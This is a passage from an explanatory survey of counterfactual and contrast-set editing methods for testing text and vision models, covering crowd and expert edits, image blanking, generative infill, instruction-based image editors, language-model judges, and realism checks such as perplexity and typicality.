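Kaushik and colleagues called their edited texts counterfactually augmented data because they meant to add them to training sets. They had two crowd workers revise each of 2,500 film reviews. Each revision took about five minutes, and the researchers rejected roughly 2% of them, mostly because the sentiment hadn't changed or the text was spam. Besides adding "not", the workers put praise in sarcastic quotation marks, turned facts into hopes ("is fantastic" became "is supposed to be fantastic") and changed ratings.

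A word-counting classifier trained on the original reviews scored 80% on originals but only 51%, about the same as guessing, on revised ones. BERT dropped much less, from 87% to 82%. On SNLI, though, BERT trained on the full dataset of 500,000 pairs fell from 90% to 54% when workers had revised the first sentence of each pair.

The workers' edits were not perfectly in-distribution. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT to tell revised reviews from originals, and it was right 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A revised review probably keeps traces of its first version, such as a list of complaints in a review that is now positive. An automatic method's edits can therefore resemble human ones without being fully realistic.

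### Contrast sets: edits by experts

Gardner and colleagues recommend that the people who built a dataset also edit its test items, because they know best what it is supposed to measure. A contrast set consists of an original item and one or more close variants, usually with a different gold label. The dataset's builders first list the abilities it should test, then sample test items and edit them with those abilities in mind. They don't look at a model's answers while editing, to avoid biasing the set towards one model's weaknesses.

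The edits depend on the task. In a sentence about an astronaut's career, changing "once she was picked" to "before she was picked" reverses the order of two events. In a debate about school uniforms, changing "worn" to "banned" turns an argument against the proposal into one for it. To test grammar, the experts changed "demanded talks with local US commanders" to "demanded talks with great urgency", so that the last phrase modifies "demanded" instead of "talks".

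The models tested were at or near the state of the art for each dataset around 2020. The last column gives the consistency score, the percentage of contrast sets in which the model gets the original and every variant right.

| Dataset | Task | Original items | Edited items | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLVR2 | Judge a sentence about two photographs | 76.4 | 61.1 | 30.1 |
| IMDb | Classify film reviews | 93.8 | 84.2 | 77.8 |
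| MATRES | Put two events in order | 73.2 | 63.3 | 40.6 |
| UD English | Find which word a phrase belongs to | 64.7 | 46.0 | 17.3 |
| PERSPECTRUM | Decide whether an argument supports a claim | 90.3 | 85.7 | 78.8 |
| DROP | Answer questions that need counting, sorting or arithmetic | 79.9 | 54.2 | 39.0 |
| Quoref | Work out whom or what a passage refers to | 70.5 | 55.4 | 29.9 |
| ROPES | Apply a stated cause and effect to a new situation | 47.7 | 32.5 | 17.6 |
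| BoolQ | Answer yes/no questions about a passage | 86.1 | 71.1 | 59.0 |
| MC-TACO | Judge when, how long or how often things happen | 38.0 | 14.0 | 8.0 |

The scores use different measures, mostly accuracy or overlap with the correct answer, so the rows aren't directly comparable. Consistency is also harder with larger sets, and an IMDb set has one variant while a BoolQ set has nearly five on average.

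To check whether the edited items were simply harder, the researchers answered at least 100 original items and their variants from each of four datasets, and nobody answered items they had written. Their scores fell by 0.4 to 3.0 points on three datasets and by 6.8 on Quoref, where the model's score fell by 15.1. So difficulty explains some of the model's drop on Quoref but little of its drop on IMDb, where the model lost 9.6 points and the researchers lost 0.4.

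These models are long out of date, and current ones would presumably do much better, but the procedure is still useful. Most datasets took one to three minutes per edit, or 17 to 50 hours for 1,000 edits, although each grammar edit took about 15 minutes. Gardner and colleagues point out that a contrast set can show that a model gets nearby cases wrong but not that it gets them all right, because no expert can write every variant.

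### Whether training on edited pairs helps

Many of these methods exist mainly to produce training data, and training on it has had mixed results. Kaushik and colleagues found that BERT trained on a mixture of original and revised film reviews scored about 4 to 5 points higher on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp texts than BERT trained on an equally large set of original reviews.

The benefit did not carry over to SNLI. Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, trained some copies of RoBERTa on 8,300 original and edited pairs and others on 8,300 ordinary pairs. Both did about equally well on a broader dataset of the same kind. The copies trained on edits did worse when the researchers appended "and false is not true" to the second sentence of each pair, which adds a negative word without changing the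 right answer.

Joshi and He (2021) offer an explanation in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. If workers reverse every label by changing the verb, the verb perfectly predicts the label within each pair, and everything else looks irrelevant, including numbers that would matter in other examples. In their simplified linear model, training on such edits is worse than training without them if the edited features carry less than about 77% of the reliable signal.

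Their experiments are consistent with this. RoBERTa scored 68% on pairs edited by replacing a word when it was trained on pairs that workers had edited by inserting words, and 75% when it was trained on ordinary pairs. Training on more varied edits gave better results on other data, even with the same number of examples. They also found that the workers' edits had strengthened the association between negative words and contradiction.

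Testers should vary their edits, because a model that detects a changed return date may still miss a changed arrival date or a shorter returns period, even though any of these edits can make the same claim false.

The best edits for training aren't always the best for testing. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) allowed larger and looser rewrites, which in some settings were better training data than minimal edits made by people. In a test, such rewrites would make it hard to tell which change had affected the answer.

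### Changing the evidence under a fixed claim

Claim-reversing edits work well for fact checking because the claim and the evidence are separate texts. The tester can change only the evidence and keep the claim word for word, so a model that ignores the evidence must give the same answer to both versions.

VitaminC gets many of its evidence pairs from Wikipedia's editing history. Schuster and colleagues collected more than 100,000 revisions that changed a fact, such as an updated count of coronavirus cases. Annotators then wrote claims that one version of the sentence supports and the other does not. People wrote both versions for an encyclopedia rather than for a test, so they are in-distribution for Wikipedia almost by definition.

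The dataset also contains synthetic revisions, like the fictional sentence about Tom Hanks. These can reverse claims that no real revision reverses, but they can also produce evidence that conflicts with what the model learned in training. With real revisions, a tester can't choose which facts editors change, and an editor who updates a number may also tidy the sentence or add a source. Shops could similarly look for pairs of real messages that differ mainly in the return date, though exact matches would be rare.

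### Name swaps against coherent passages

Research on conflicts between a model's memory and its input has shown that the choice of editing method can change a study's conclusion. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) replaced the answer to a question in a passage with another name of the same type. The models often gave the original answer anyway, which suggested that they relied too much on what they had memorised.

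Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that simple name swaps were part of the reason models kept their original answers. They first asked each language model a question to find out what it believed, then had a language model write a whole new passage supporting a different answer. The models tended to keep their original answers when given name swaps, but usually accepted the new answer when given coherent passages. A tester who used only one of these methods would have misjudged how readily the models change their answers.

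The swap is hard to interpret when other details in the passage still support the original answer. For example, if a tester changes "Paris" to "Rome" in a passage about the Eiffel Tower but leaves in the Seine and the French government, a model that answers "Paris" may have ignored the passage or may have relied on those details. The coherent passage removes this ambiguity, but it changes many sentences at once and may support the new answer more strongly than the original supported the old one. I think the coherent passage is better for testing whether evidence can change a model's answer at all, while a swap with every related detail corrected is better for finding out which fact changed the answer.

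The table applies the three conditions to each method. The parcel edits are invented.

| Method | Possible edit to the parcel message | Reverses the claim? | In-distribution? | Local? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion or mask symbol | "I sent it back" or "on ####" | Rarely; the truth becomes unknown | Deleting one word does little harm; masks and large gaps look strange | Yes |
| Adding "not" | "I did not send it back on 20 March" | Only if the fact has two possible values | Usually | Yes, but "not" can give the answer away |
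| Swap by rule | "20 April" | Yes, if the rule includes the deadline | Yes, unless other details contradict it | Yes |
| Masked-model infill | "20 March" again, or "21 March" | Only by luck | Usually | Yes |
| MiCE | Any small change that makes the model say "late" | Not reliably; it aims at the prediction | Usually | Fairly; it changes 17% to 33% of words |
| Polyjuice | "21 March", "20 April" or "a Tuesday" | For 37% to 60% of labelled edits | Mostly | Usually |
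| CORE | "at the end of April, after two complaints" | Often, but someone must check | Usually | Less so; it can import other details |
| Prompted model with a feedback loop | "20 April", or a longer rewrite | Often for reviews, less reliably for sentence pairs | Usually | Worse with repeated rewriting |
| Crowd or expert edits | "20 April", with related details corrected | Yes, after checking | Mostly; crowd edits leave traces | Yes, if the editor is careful |
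| Real revisions, as in VitaminC | A real message with a later date | Yes, for claims written to fit | Yes | Not always; other wording may differ |
| Coherent new passage | A new message about a late return | Yes, after checking | Usually | No |

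## Ways of editing images, and which of them work

A tester can change "20 March" to "20 April" in a text in a few seconds, but turning a traffic light green in a photograph means changing hundreds of pixels so that they still look like part of the scene. Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016), in *Making the V in VQA Matter*, called such fine-grained editing "simply not possible in real images". Researchers used substitutes, such as hiding the light or finding a different photograph, and some remain common even though good image editors now exist.

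### Blanking, blurring and adding noise

Covering the traffic light with a black square hides its colour but doesn't make the claim false. The right answer to "What colour is the light?" becomes "I can't see it". *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (Sun, Ji and colleagues, 2026) offered models that option while gradually blurring the decisive part of an image. Without that option, a model has to guess, and "red" is a sensible guess if the cars in front are standing still.

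Blanking also pushes some models towards particular wrong answers. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) removed small square patches from photographs and compared two image classifiers. The first, ResNet-50, is a convolutional network, which slides filters across the whole picture and can't process a picture with a hole in it, so they painted the patches black. The second, a vision transformer, cuts the picture into patches and turns each into a token, so they could drop the tokens for the removed patches.

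When researchers blacked out half of each photograph, ResNet-50's answers shifted towards a few unrelated categories such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Its answers changed quickly even when the researchers blacked out the least important patches first. Once a quarter of the picture was black, most of its new answers had little to do with what was still visible. The vision transformer usually kept its original answer or gave a related one.

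This bias can invalidate a test. Jain and colleagues blacked out the regions that an explanation method had marked as most important to ResNet-50, and the model's answers changed about as fast as when they blacked out random regions. So if a model stops answering "red" after a tester blanks the light, the tester should at least blank an equally large area elsewhere and see whether that has the same effect.

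Noise is no better. Jain and colleagues got very similar results with the average colour of the dataset, a random colour for each image and a random colour for each pixel. Blurring reduced the bias but didn't remove it, and people could still roughly tell what a fully blurred photograph showed, so some of the evidence remained. This is a particular problem for the traffic light, because a blurred red light is a red smudge and the claim may still be true.

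Most current vision-language models process images with a vision transformer, so they are probably less affected by this bias than ResNet-50 was. The transformer in the study was much less affected, even with black patches. But a tester who can only upload pictures can't drop tokens, because that requires access to the model's internals. Dropping tokens also leaves the colour of the light unknown, just as a black square does.

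Both approaches are still in use. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026) compares six ways of hiding parts of an input from a 4-billion-parameter model. Its own method blocks the model's attention to the hidden tokens, partly because black pixels still carry information. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) uses software that finds the object a question mentions and blurs that region. When the software can't find the object, it alters the whole image. This happened for about 19% of the questions in one benchmark, mostly questions about charts.

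### Generative infill

Instead of a black square, a generative model can put something plausible in the gap. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, used this to estimate what a classifier would answer if it had not seen a region r:

p(class | x without r) = average of p(class | x with r refilled), over plausible refills.

This is the image counterpart of averaging a text classifier's output over BERT's guesses for a missing word. Chang and colleagues compared six ways of filling the gap. The three simple ones were the average colour of the training images, a blurred copy and random colours. The other three, which used the surrounding pixels, were a local average, a variational autoencoder and CA-GAN, a network trained to complete images.

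In the first test, random pixels were hidden in 1,000 photographs, which should leave the object recognisable. The classifier gave the correct category the highest probability when the autoencoder or CA-GAN filled the gaps, and did much worse when they were filled with average colour, blur or random colours. This is good evidence that realistic infill disturbs a classifier less.

There is mixed evidence that infill locates the important pixels better. Chang and colleagues used each method to search for a small region that was enough to preserve the classifier's answer, then drew a box around it. With CA-GAN, 57.0% of the boxes overlapped too little with the boxes people had drawn around the object, the worst result of the six methods. The others ranged from 46.7% to 53.1%. However, a fixed box in the centre of every image failed only 46.9% of the time, so this is a poor measure. CA-GAN did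 best by a wide margin on another measure, which crops the photograph to the box and checks whether the classifier still recognises the object.

Agarwal and Nguyen (2019), in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, added infill to three existing explanation methods. They report more plausible images and more accurate explanations for all three. But infill makes the results depend on a second model, which is why *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* leaves it out of its comparison.

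The main problem with using infill to reverse a claim is that the tester doesn't specify what should fill the gap. If the tester cuts out the lit lamp, the infill model may paint another red one, because the waiting cars make red plausible. If the tester cuts out the whole traffic light, the infill model may paint sky, and then "the light is red" refers to a light that is no longer in the image.

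Infill works for claims that something is present. Painting sky over the traffic light makes "there is a traffic light at this junction" false, provided no other light is visible. *MissingBench-Verified* (Luo, Guo and Qian, 2026) uses this kind of edit, pairing each of 452 real photographs with a copy in which one essential part of an object is missing. Three annotators answered the same question as the models without knowing which images were edited, and 98% of their individual answers on the edited images were correct. Removing the part therefore changed the correct answer to "not visible", which a black square over the part would not have done.

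### Pasting in a patch

A tester can also cut a green light out of another photograph and paste it over the red one. This makes the model's claim false and leaves every pixel outside the patch unchanged. But the patch may look unrealistic because its brightness, sharpness or camera angle doesn't match the rest of the picture.

Researchers have used pasting mostly to separate objects from their usual surroundings. For example, the Waterbirds dataset, mentioned in *COCO-Counterfactuals* (Le, Lal and Howard, 2023), was made by pasting land birds and seabirds onto land and sea backgrounds. The correct answer depends only on the bird, so changing the background tests whether it affects the classifier's answer. Pasting in a green light instead keeps the background and changes the correct answer.

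### Editing an image through its caption

Early text-to-image models could produce realistic pictures, but changing one word of a prompt often changed the whole picture. Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues (2023), in *LANCE*, built a pipeline that keeps most of the original photograph. It works as follows:

1. A captioning model describes the photograph, for example "a group of husky dogs pulling a dog sled across a snow covered field".
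2. A language model changes one aspect of the caption: the subject, an object, an adjective, the background or the type of image. It might replace "husky dogs" with "schnauzer". The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model for this on about 600 examples that GPT-3.5 had written.
3. A filter discards the new caption if the changed words are too close in meaning to the photograph's correct label, here "dog sled".
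4. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, works backwards from the photograph to the noise that would produce it, then generates a new image from that noise and the new caption. It reuses parts of its internal attention pattern from the original so that the layout stays similar.
5. A second filter checks that the image has changed in the way the caption did.
6. The tested classifier labels the originals and the edited images, and the researchers compare its accuracy on the two sets.

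The second filter uses CLIP, a model that turns images and texts into comparable vectors. If T is the vector for a caption and I the vector for an image, it relies on the similarity in direction between two differences:

cos(T(new caption) − T(old caption), I(x′) − I(x)).

A high value means that the picture and the caption changed in similar ways. It doesn't prove that nothing else changed.

Prabhu and colleagues tested four models on 15 categories that classifiers often recognise by their surroundings. They also ran the photographs through the image generator without changing the captions, to see whether processing alone lowered accuracy. The table gives accuracy in percent.

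| Model | Original photographs | Reconstructed, caption unchanged | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.86 | 79.86 | 74.01 |
| ViT-B | 85.42 | 85.42 | 79.00 |
| ConvNext | 85.42 | 85.24 | 81.18 |
| CLIP | 56.25 | 55.90 | 48.27 |

The reconstructed photographs are a valuable control for traces left by the generator. Accuracy on them stayed within 0.4 points of accuracy on the originals, so those traces probably explain little of the drop on edited images. The control isn't conclusive, because accuracy can stay the same when newly wrong answers are offset by newly right ones, and an edit may leave stronger traces than a reconstruction.

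Fifteen people rated 50 of the edited images. Their average scores out of 5 were 4.2 for realism, 4.5 for making only relevant changes and 3.7 for carrying out the edit. They found the original label still plausible for 95% of the images. Some of the failures changed more than the edit called for. For example, turning a woman into a lifeguard also changed her apparent gender and made her muscular.

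LANCE tries to keep the correct label, so it doesn't reverse claims. An unchanged answer is usually right, and a changed one suggests that the model relied on something irrelevant, such as the breed of dog in front of a sled. On the traffic-light photograph, LANCE would keep the red light and change the weather or the colour of a car. To reverse the claim, a tester could use the same pipeline but replace "red" with "green" in the caption, although LANCE's first filter is designed to discard edits of this kind.

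Le and colleagues used similar tools to change what a caption describes, but generated both images. They replaced one noun in a caption, so that two men working in the kitchen of a restaurant became two men working in the kitchen of a house. For each pair of captions, Stable Diffusion then produced 100 candidate pairs of images. They used CLIP to discard poor matches and choose the best remaining pair. This produced usable image pairs for 17,410 of the 24,508 caption pairs.

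If both images are generated, neither looks more artificial than the other, so a model can't use traces of the generator to tell them apart. But because neither is a photograph, the test is weaker evidence of how a model handles photographs. This method also can't test a claim a model has already made about a particular real image.

The pairs were also unreliable. Human annotators chose the intended caption for 79% of the images generated from original captions. For images generated from altered captions, they chose the intended caption only 67% of the time and the other caption of the pair 18% of the time. Flava, a vision-language model, ranked the right image for a caption first about 16% less often with the generated images than with real photographs. The difference shrank to 3% when the researchers kept only the pairs that people had matched correctly, though part of that improvement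 may have come from having fewer images to search.

### Giving an image editor a written instruction

Current image editors accept a photograph and an instruction such as "make the traffic light green". Ding and colleagues' test of explanations uses this kind of edit to change a red light to green. Sun and colleagues describe in detail a larger pipeline that they built to train and test small vision-language models, but it would suit most tests of claims about images.

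They start from 5,079 multiple-choice questions about images, each with a known correct answer. A vision-language model, Qwen3.8-27B, acts as the planner. It sees the image, the question, the options and the correct answer, and chooses one wrong option that a single local edit could make true. The planner has to follow these rules:

- The edit may change only one object or one attribute.
- Afterwards, the chosen option must be clearly true and the original answer clearly false.
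- The edit may not depend on tiny details, a new camera angle or a major rearrangement of the scene.
- The instruction must say what is in the image now and where, what it should become, which material and style to keep, and what else must stay the same.

The planner can decline if no option qualifies. For the traffic light, the options might be red, green, amber and off. The planner could choose green and write: "The traffic light above the junction shows red in its top lamp. Turn that lamp off and light the bottom lamp green. Keep the housing, the cars, the pedestrians, the road, the framing and the daylight unchanged."

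An image editor, Qwen-Image-3.0, carries out the instruction. It succeeded in 4,396 of 5,079 attempts (86.6%). A vision-language model then compared each edited image with its original, and 2,959 pairs passed (58.3% of all attempts). Editing took 16.94 hours with two parallel processes and cost about 643 yuan (roughly 90 US dollars), or about 3 US cents per accepted pair, not counting the planner and the verifier.

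So a tester should expect to lose two edits in five, but at this price that hardly matters. A bigger problem is that the rules exclude small details and changes of viewpoint, so the surviving pairs mostly test claims about things that are easy to see and edit.

The verification also looks weaker than described. Sun and colleagues say the verifier accepts a pair only if the correct answer changes and the rest of the scene doesn't. But under their published prompt, the verifier scores how faithfully the edited image follows the instruction, and the prompt doesn't include the question. If the planner's instruction left two answers plausible, an image that followed it perfectly could still get a high score.

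The edited images may also be easier than the originals. Sun and colleagues tested three large recent models on 594 pairs:

| Model | Correct on originals | Correct on edited images | Correct on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 70.0% | 72.9% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 54.4% | 79.6% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3.8 | 72.1% | 79.3% | 57.6% |

All three models did better on the edited images, DeepSeek-V4.1 by 25 points. This may be because the planner avoids subtle edits and the editor makes the changed object conspicuous, or because some of the original questions have wrong reference answers. Either would make these figures a poor measure of how often a model misses a change in the evidence. Qwen3.8 may also have an advantage because it chose the edits.

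The editor also always returns a square of 1024 by 1024 pixels. If the original is a wide dashboard photograph, the edited image differs from it in shape as well as in the colour of the light. A tester can crop the original to a square before editing, or paste the edited light back into the original photograph. Following LANCE, the tester can also run each original through the editor with an instruction that changes nothing and check that the model's answer stays the same.

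### Rendering or rearranging the scene

A tester who controls the scene can change it directly instead of editing the image. In a driving simulator, one command turns a traffic light green, and the software recomputes the glow on the road and the reflections in the cars. Everything else can stay identical. However, simulated streets don't look exactly like dashboard footage, and clip art looks even less like real footage. Goyal and colleagues describe an earlier project in which people rearranged clip-art scenes until the answer to a question changed, which was easy to do but produced pictures very unlike photographs.

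Rearranging physical objects gives real images. In *Contrast Sets for Evaluating Language-Guided Robot Policies*, Anwar, Gupta and Thomason (2024) did this for robots that follow spoken-style instructions such as "go to the bed, then to the couch". They changed either the instruction or the scene. Some changes altered the correct behaviour, such as moving the couch to another corner, and others didn't, such as moving a chair that wasn't in the way.

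For the physical robot, five participants each designed a furniture layout and wrote an instruction for it. Setting up a new layout required moving objects a total of 8.8 metres on average, while making four variants of an existing layout required moving them about 1 metre. Anwar and colleagues could therefore run many more tests for the same effort, and the average results soon came close to those from the full set of new layouts.

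The variants also revealed specific weaknesses. In a simulated task with coloured blocks, the researchers changed "right" to "left" in an instruction, and the robot kept pushing the block to the right. In the furnished room, the robot made full progress on one instruction in three runs but averaged 33% progress after the researchers reworded it without changing its meaning.

Physically rearranging a scene meets all three conditions when the researcher can move one object without changing anything else. This doesn't scale to thousands of images, and most testers can't control something like a public traffic light. Testers can instead use two frames from the same dashboard video, taken just before and just after the light turns green. If the cars haven't moved yet, the frames would show nearly the same scene but have different correct answers.

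### Finding a second real photograph

Another option is to search existing photographs for a similar one for which the question has a different answer. Goyal and colleagues did this on a large scale for VQA, a dataset of questions about photographs. Models could often guess the answers without using the photograph. For questions that began "Do you see a", for example, always answering "yes" scored 87%.

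For each question, crowd workers saw the 24 photographs most similar to the original. They picked one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer, and ten other workers then answered the question for the new photograph. For 22% of the questions, none of the 24 was suitable. For about 9%, the most common new answer was the same as the old one. Real photographs are always realistic, but someone still has to check that the answer changed.

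The best model of the time scored 60.4% on the original questions and 54.2% on the new, balanced set. A model given only the questions dropped by a similar amount, from 48.2% to 41.4%. This fits Goyal and colleagues' explanation that the models had relied on guesses from the wording.

*NaturalBench* (2024) automates much of this work. It finds pairs of captioned photographs that CLIP and a similar model confuse, and gives their captions to ChatGPT. ChatGPT writes one question whose answer is "yes" for the first photograph and "no" for the second, and another with the answers reversed. Two people then answer each question for each photograph, and the question stays in the benchmark only if they agree on the correct answers. A model earns the group score only when it answers both questions correctly for both photographs. GPT-3.5, which couldn't see the images, did no better than chance on this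 score even after training on half of the benchmark. People scored above 90%, and GPT-4o, now an old model, scored more than 50 points lower.

This method is weakest on locality. A photograph of a green light probably shows another junction, with different cars and pedestrians. Those differences don't matter much if the question is only what colour the light is, but they do if the question is whether the car should wait.

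### Keeping the image and changing the question

A tester can avoid editing the image by changing the question instead. The GQA dataset contains questions about photographs, and each photograph has a scene graph that lists its objects, their attributes and their relative positions. *Automatic Generation of Contrast Sets from Scene Graphs* (Bitton, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2021) uses these graphs to change questions so that the correct answer also changes. For example, one photograph shows a fence near a puddle, so the answer to "Is there a fence near the puddle?" is "yes". The program replaces the fence with an object that isn't in the scene graph, such as a wall, to produce "Is there a wall near the puddle?" with the answer "no".

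The program could change about 29,000 questions, or 22% of the validation set. Of the two models tested, MAC fell from 64.9% accuracy on the original questions to 51.5% on the changed ones, and LXMERT fell from 83.9% to 67.2%. Human accuracy on a sample fell less, from 76.6% to 72.3%. Bitton and colleagues attribute most of the human drop to errors in the scene graphs, such as leaving out an object that appears in the photograph. An omission like this can make "no" the official answer when the right answer is "yes".

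For the traffic light, the tester would ask "Is the light green?" instead of "Is the light red?". This keeps the photograph realistic and tests whether the model can reject a false description. But the light stays red, so the original claim remains true, and the test can't show whether the model would notice if the light changed.

### How the methods compare

The table applies the three conditions to the claim "the light is red". It assumes that the reference distribution is dashboard photographs.

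| Method | What happens to the photograph | Reverses the claim? | In-distribution? | Local? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blanking or noise | A black or speckled square covers the light | No; the truth becomes unknown | No | Yes |
| Blurring | The light becomes a red smudge | No; the claim may still be true | Rarely | Yes |
| Generative infill | The gap shows a new lamp or sky | Only by luck, but works for claims that something is present | Usually | Mostly |
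| Pasted patch | A green light from another photograph covers the red one | Yes | Depends on how well the patch matches | Yes, but old reflections remain |
| LANCE | The light stays red and the weather changes | No, by design | Mostly | Mostly |
| COCO-Counterfactuals | The generator makes two new images, one per caption | Often, but someone must check | No; neither image is a photograph | Partly |
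| Editor with a written instruction | The light turns green | Usually, after checking | Usually, apart from traces of the editor | Usually, after checking |
| Simulator | The software switches the light | Yes | Only as far as the simulator is realistic | Yes |
| Physical rearrangement | Someone changes the real scene and takes another photograph | Yes | Yes, if the new arrangement is ordinary | Yes, with care |
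| Second real photograph | The tester finds another junction with a green light | Yes, after checking | Yes | No |
| Changed question | Nothing | No; it tests a different claim | Yes | Yes |

For testing most claims about photographs, an image editor that follows written instructions is now the best starting point. Simulators and physical scenes are better when the tester needs to know exactly what changed.

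Images are harder to edit than text partly because one fact can affect many parts of a picture. A red light may tint a wet road and the bonnet of the nearest car, and removing a parked van means removing its shadow too. A tester can search a message for other mentions of a date, but can easily overlook a faint reflection. Editing may also make a photograph differ from a camera's output in sharpness, noise or compression over its whole area, whereas "20 April" consists of the same characters whether a tester or a customer typed it.

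Images are easier than text in other ways. The question can stay the same word for word, so rewording can't explain a changed answer. A tester can find unintended changes by comparing the two images pixel by pixel, while unintended changes in the meaning of a rewritten paragraph are harder to find. An image also has no equivalent of the word "not", so an editor who makes "the light is red" false has to show what colour the light is instead.

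## Checking that an edit reversed the claim and nothing else

Every editing method produces some bad edits, so the tester has to check each edit before running the model. Each of the three conditions needs its own checks.

### Did the truth change?

The most direct check is to show people the edited input and ask them for the correct answer. They shouldn't see the original or know which answer the editor intended, because either could lead them to that answer. They also need a "can't tell" option for edits that leave the correct answer unknown.

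Reviewers also need to see all the evidence. Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built *SugarCrepe*, a benchmark of photographs with true and altered captions. They point out that changing "a man and a child sitting on a sofa" to "a man and a girl" may leave the caption true, and a reviewer can tell only by looking at the photograph. They therefore checked the altered captions against the images by hand.

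A tester can instead compute the answer if there is a structured description of the input, such as the state of a driving simulator. For the parcel, the description needs only the arrival date a, the number of days allowed w and the return date r:

late = 1 if r − a > w, and 0 otherwise.

With r = 20 April, r − a is 48 days and w is 30, so the return is late. This check is easy and exact, but only if the description matches the input. Descriptions can omit details: Bitton and colleagues' scene graphs left out visible objects, and a customer might mention that the shop had extended the deadline, which the three values would not capture. The tester should read those values from the finished message rather than from the edit instructions, which the editor may not have followed.

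### Language models as judges

In *Truth or Twist?*, Wang and colleagues tested language models as judges. Five models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families edited news articles, sentences from film reviews and SNLI pairs so that a different label would apply. One of the two prompting methods first picks out key words, and the other first names the features behind the label. Fifteen judge models then labelled the edited texts. Ninety native English speakers labelled samples of 45 edits, which gave a human flip rate for each editor, method and dataset.

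The researchers grouped the judges by their relation to the editor. A judge could be the same model, another model from the same family, a distilled model (one with the editor's architecture and size, trained on a stronger model's output), or an independent model from another family, with or without fine-tuning on the dataset in question. For each kind of judge, they divided the number of times it came closest to the human flip rate by the number of times it came furthest from it. The ratio was 2.17 for independent judges without fine-tuning, 0.83 for distilled judges and 0.54 for independent judges with fine-tuning.

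The fine-tuned judges were bad at detecting label flips, although they were very good at the ordinary task. A fine-tuned BERT scored about 95 out of 100 on unedited news articles, while no language model scored above 85. But on one set of edited articles, it found label flips in 35% of cases, while people found them in 80%. Perhaps it had learned which words go with which topic, and the edits left most of those words in place.

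Even the best judges' flip rates differed from the human rate by an average of 22.78 percentage points. They usually counted too few flips in news articles and SNLI pairs, and too many in film reviews. Llama 3 70B counted label changes in 86% of the film-review edits it had made with one method, while people counted them in 42%. Phi-4, an independent model, counted them in 85%, so the overcount wasn't simply due to Llama's bias towards its own edits.

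Some edits produce text with no clear label. An editor trying to turn an article about a baseball game into a "business" article wrote that the pitcher "struck out 14 deals" and that a team ended a losing streak in the stock market. The edited article is still mostly about baseball.

Wang and colleagues conclude that people have to stay involved. That seems right, but their human figures are an unreliable standard. The annotators agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), yet the human flip rate for SNLI was exactly 100% for all ten combinations of editor and method. The researchers suspect that inserted keywords swayed the annotators. When there was no majority, which happens whenever two annotators disagree, the researchers chose the label themselves. With only 45 edits in each sample, chance can also move a flip rate by about 13 percentage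 points in either direction.

The study also compares totals, but a judge can match the human flip rate while disagreeing with people about which edits changed the label. A tester needs the right label for each edit. Current models are probably better judges than those in the study, but a tester should still have people label a sample of edits and compare their labels with the judge's, edit by edit.

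### Keeping only the edits that changed the answer

Keeping only the edits that change the tested model's answer makes the test circular. Suppose that 80 of 100 edits really make a return late and 20 don't. The model changes its answer on 60 of the 80 and, wrongly, on 10 of the 20, so it misses a quarter of the reversals. But a tester who keeps only those 70 edits will find that the model changes its answer every time, and 10 of the 70 will have the wrong gold label.

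Searching for edits this way can also produce changes that no person would notice. In *Uncertainty Estimation and Out-of-Distribution Detection for Counterfactual Explanations*, Delaney, Greene and Keane (2021) took handwritten digits that a classifier had mislabeled, such as a 5 labeled as a 3, and looked for similar images that it would label correctly. One method searched for a minimal change to the pixels, and the result often looked identical to the original. Retrieving the most similar real 5 from the training data gave more realistic images but required larger changes.

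A judge model can introduce a milder form of the same circularity. If it shares the tested model's blind spots, it will reject some of the edits that the tested model would have misread, so the judge should be unrelated to both the tested model and the editor. Keeping only edits that the tested model gets wrong is no better, because it exaggerates the model's errors.

### Does the edited input look real?

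For text, the usual automatic check is perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts each word from the words before it:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁)).

A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice between 20 equally likely words. Real customers make typos and leave out words, so a polished message from a language model can easily have a lower perplexity than any real message in the shop's inbox. Low perplexity is therefore an unreliable sign of realism, though it is often treated as one. The tester should compare each edit's perplexity with the range for real messages and be suspicious of edits at either end.

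The corresponding check for images trains a generative model on the reference distribution to estimate p(x), the probability density of an image, and rejects edits with a low density. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) showed that this can fail badly. The researchers trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and measured the bits per dimension for new images, where a lower number means a higher likelihood. New CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464, and pictures of house numbers averaged 2.389. Across the 3,072 dimensions of each image, the gap amounts to about 3,300 bits, so the model assigned a typical picture of a house number about 2³³⁰⁰ times the likelihood of a typical photograph of the kind it was trained on. Two other types of generative model had the same problem.

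### Why a likely input may not be typical

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and someone tosses it 1,000 times. The most likely single sequence is 1,000 heads, but nobody will ever see it. Almost every sequence that occurs has about 600 heads, because there are vastly more such sequences.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, apply this idea to images. Take a normal distribution over images, centred on a plain grey one, with the same spread σ in each of d dimensions. The grey image has the highest density, but nearly all samples lie at a distance of about σ√d from it and look like noise. The samples come from the distribution's typical set, which contains inputs whose negative log-likelihood is close to its average H:

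|−log p(x) − H| ≤ ε.

The test estimates H from the training data and sets the threshold ε using held-out data. It rejects inputs that are either too likely or too unlikely, so it can't detect a strange image whose likelihood falls in the normal range.

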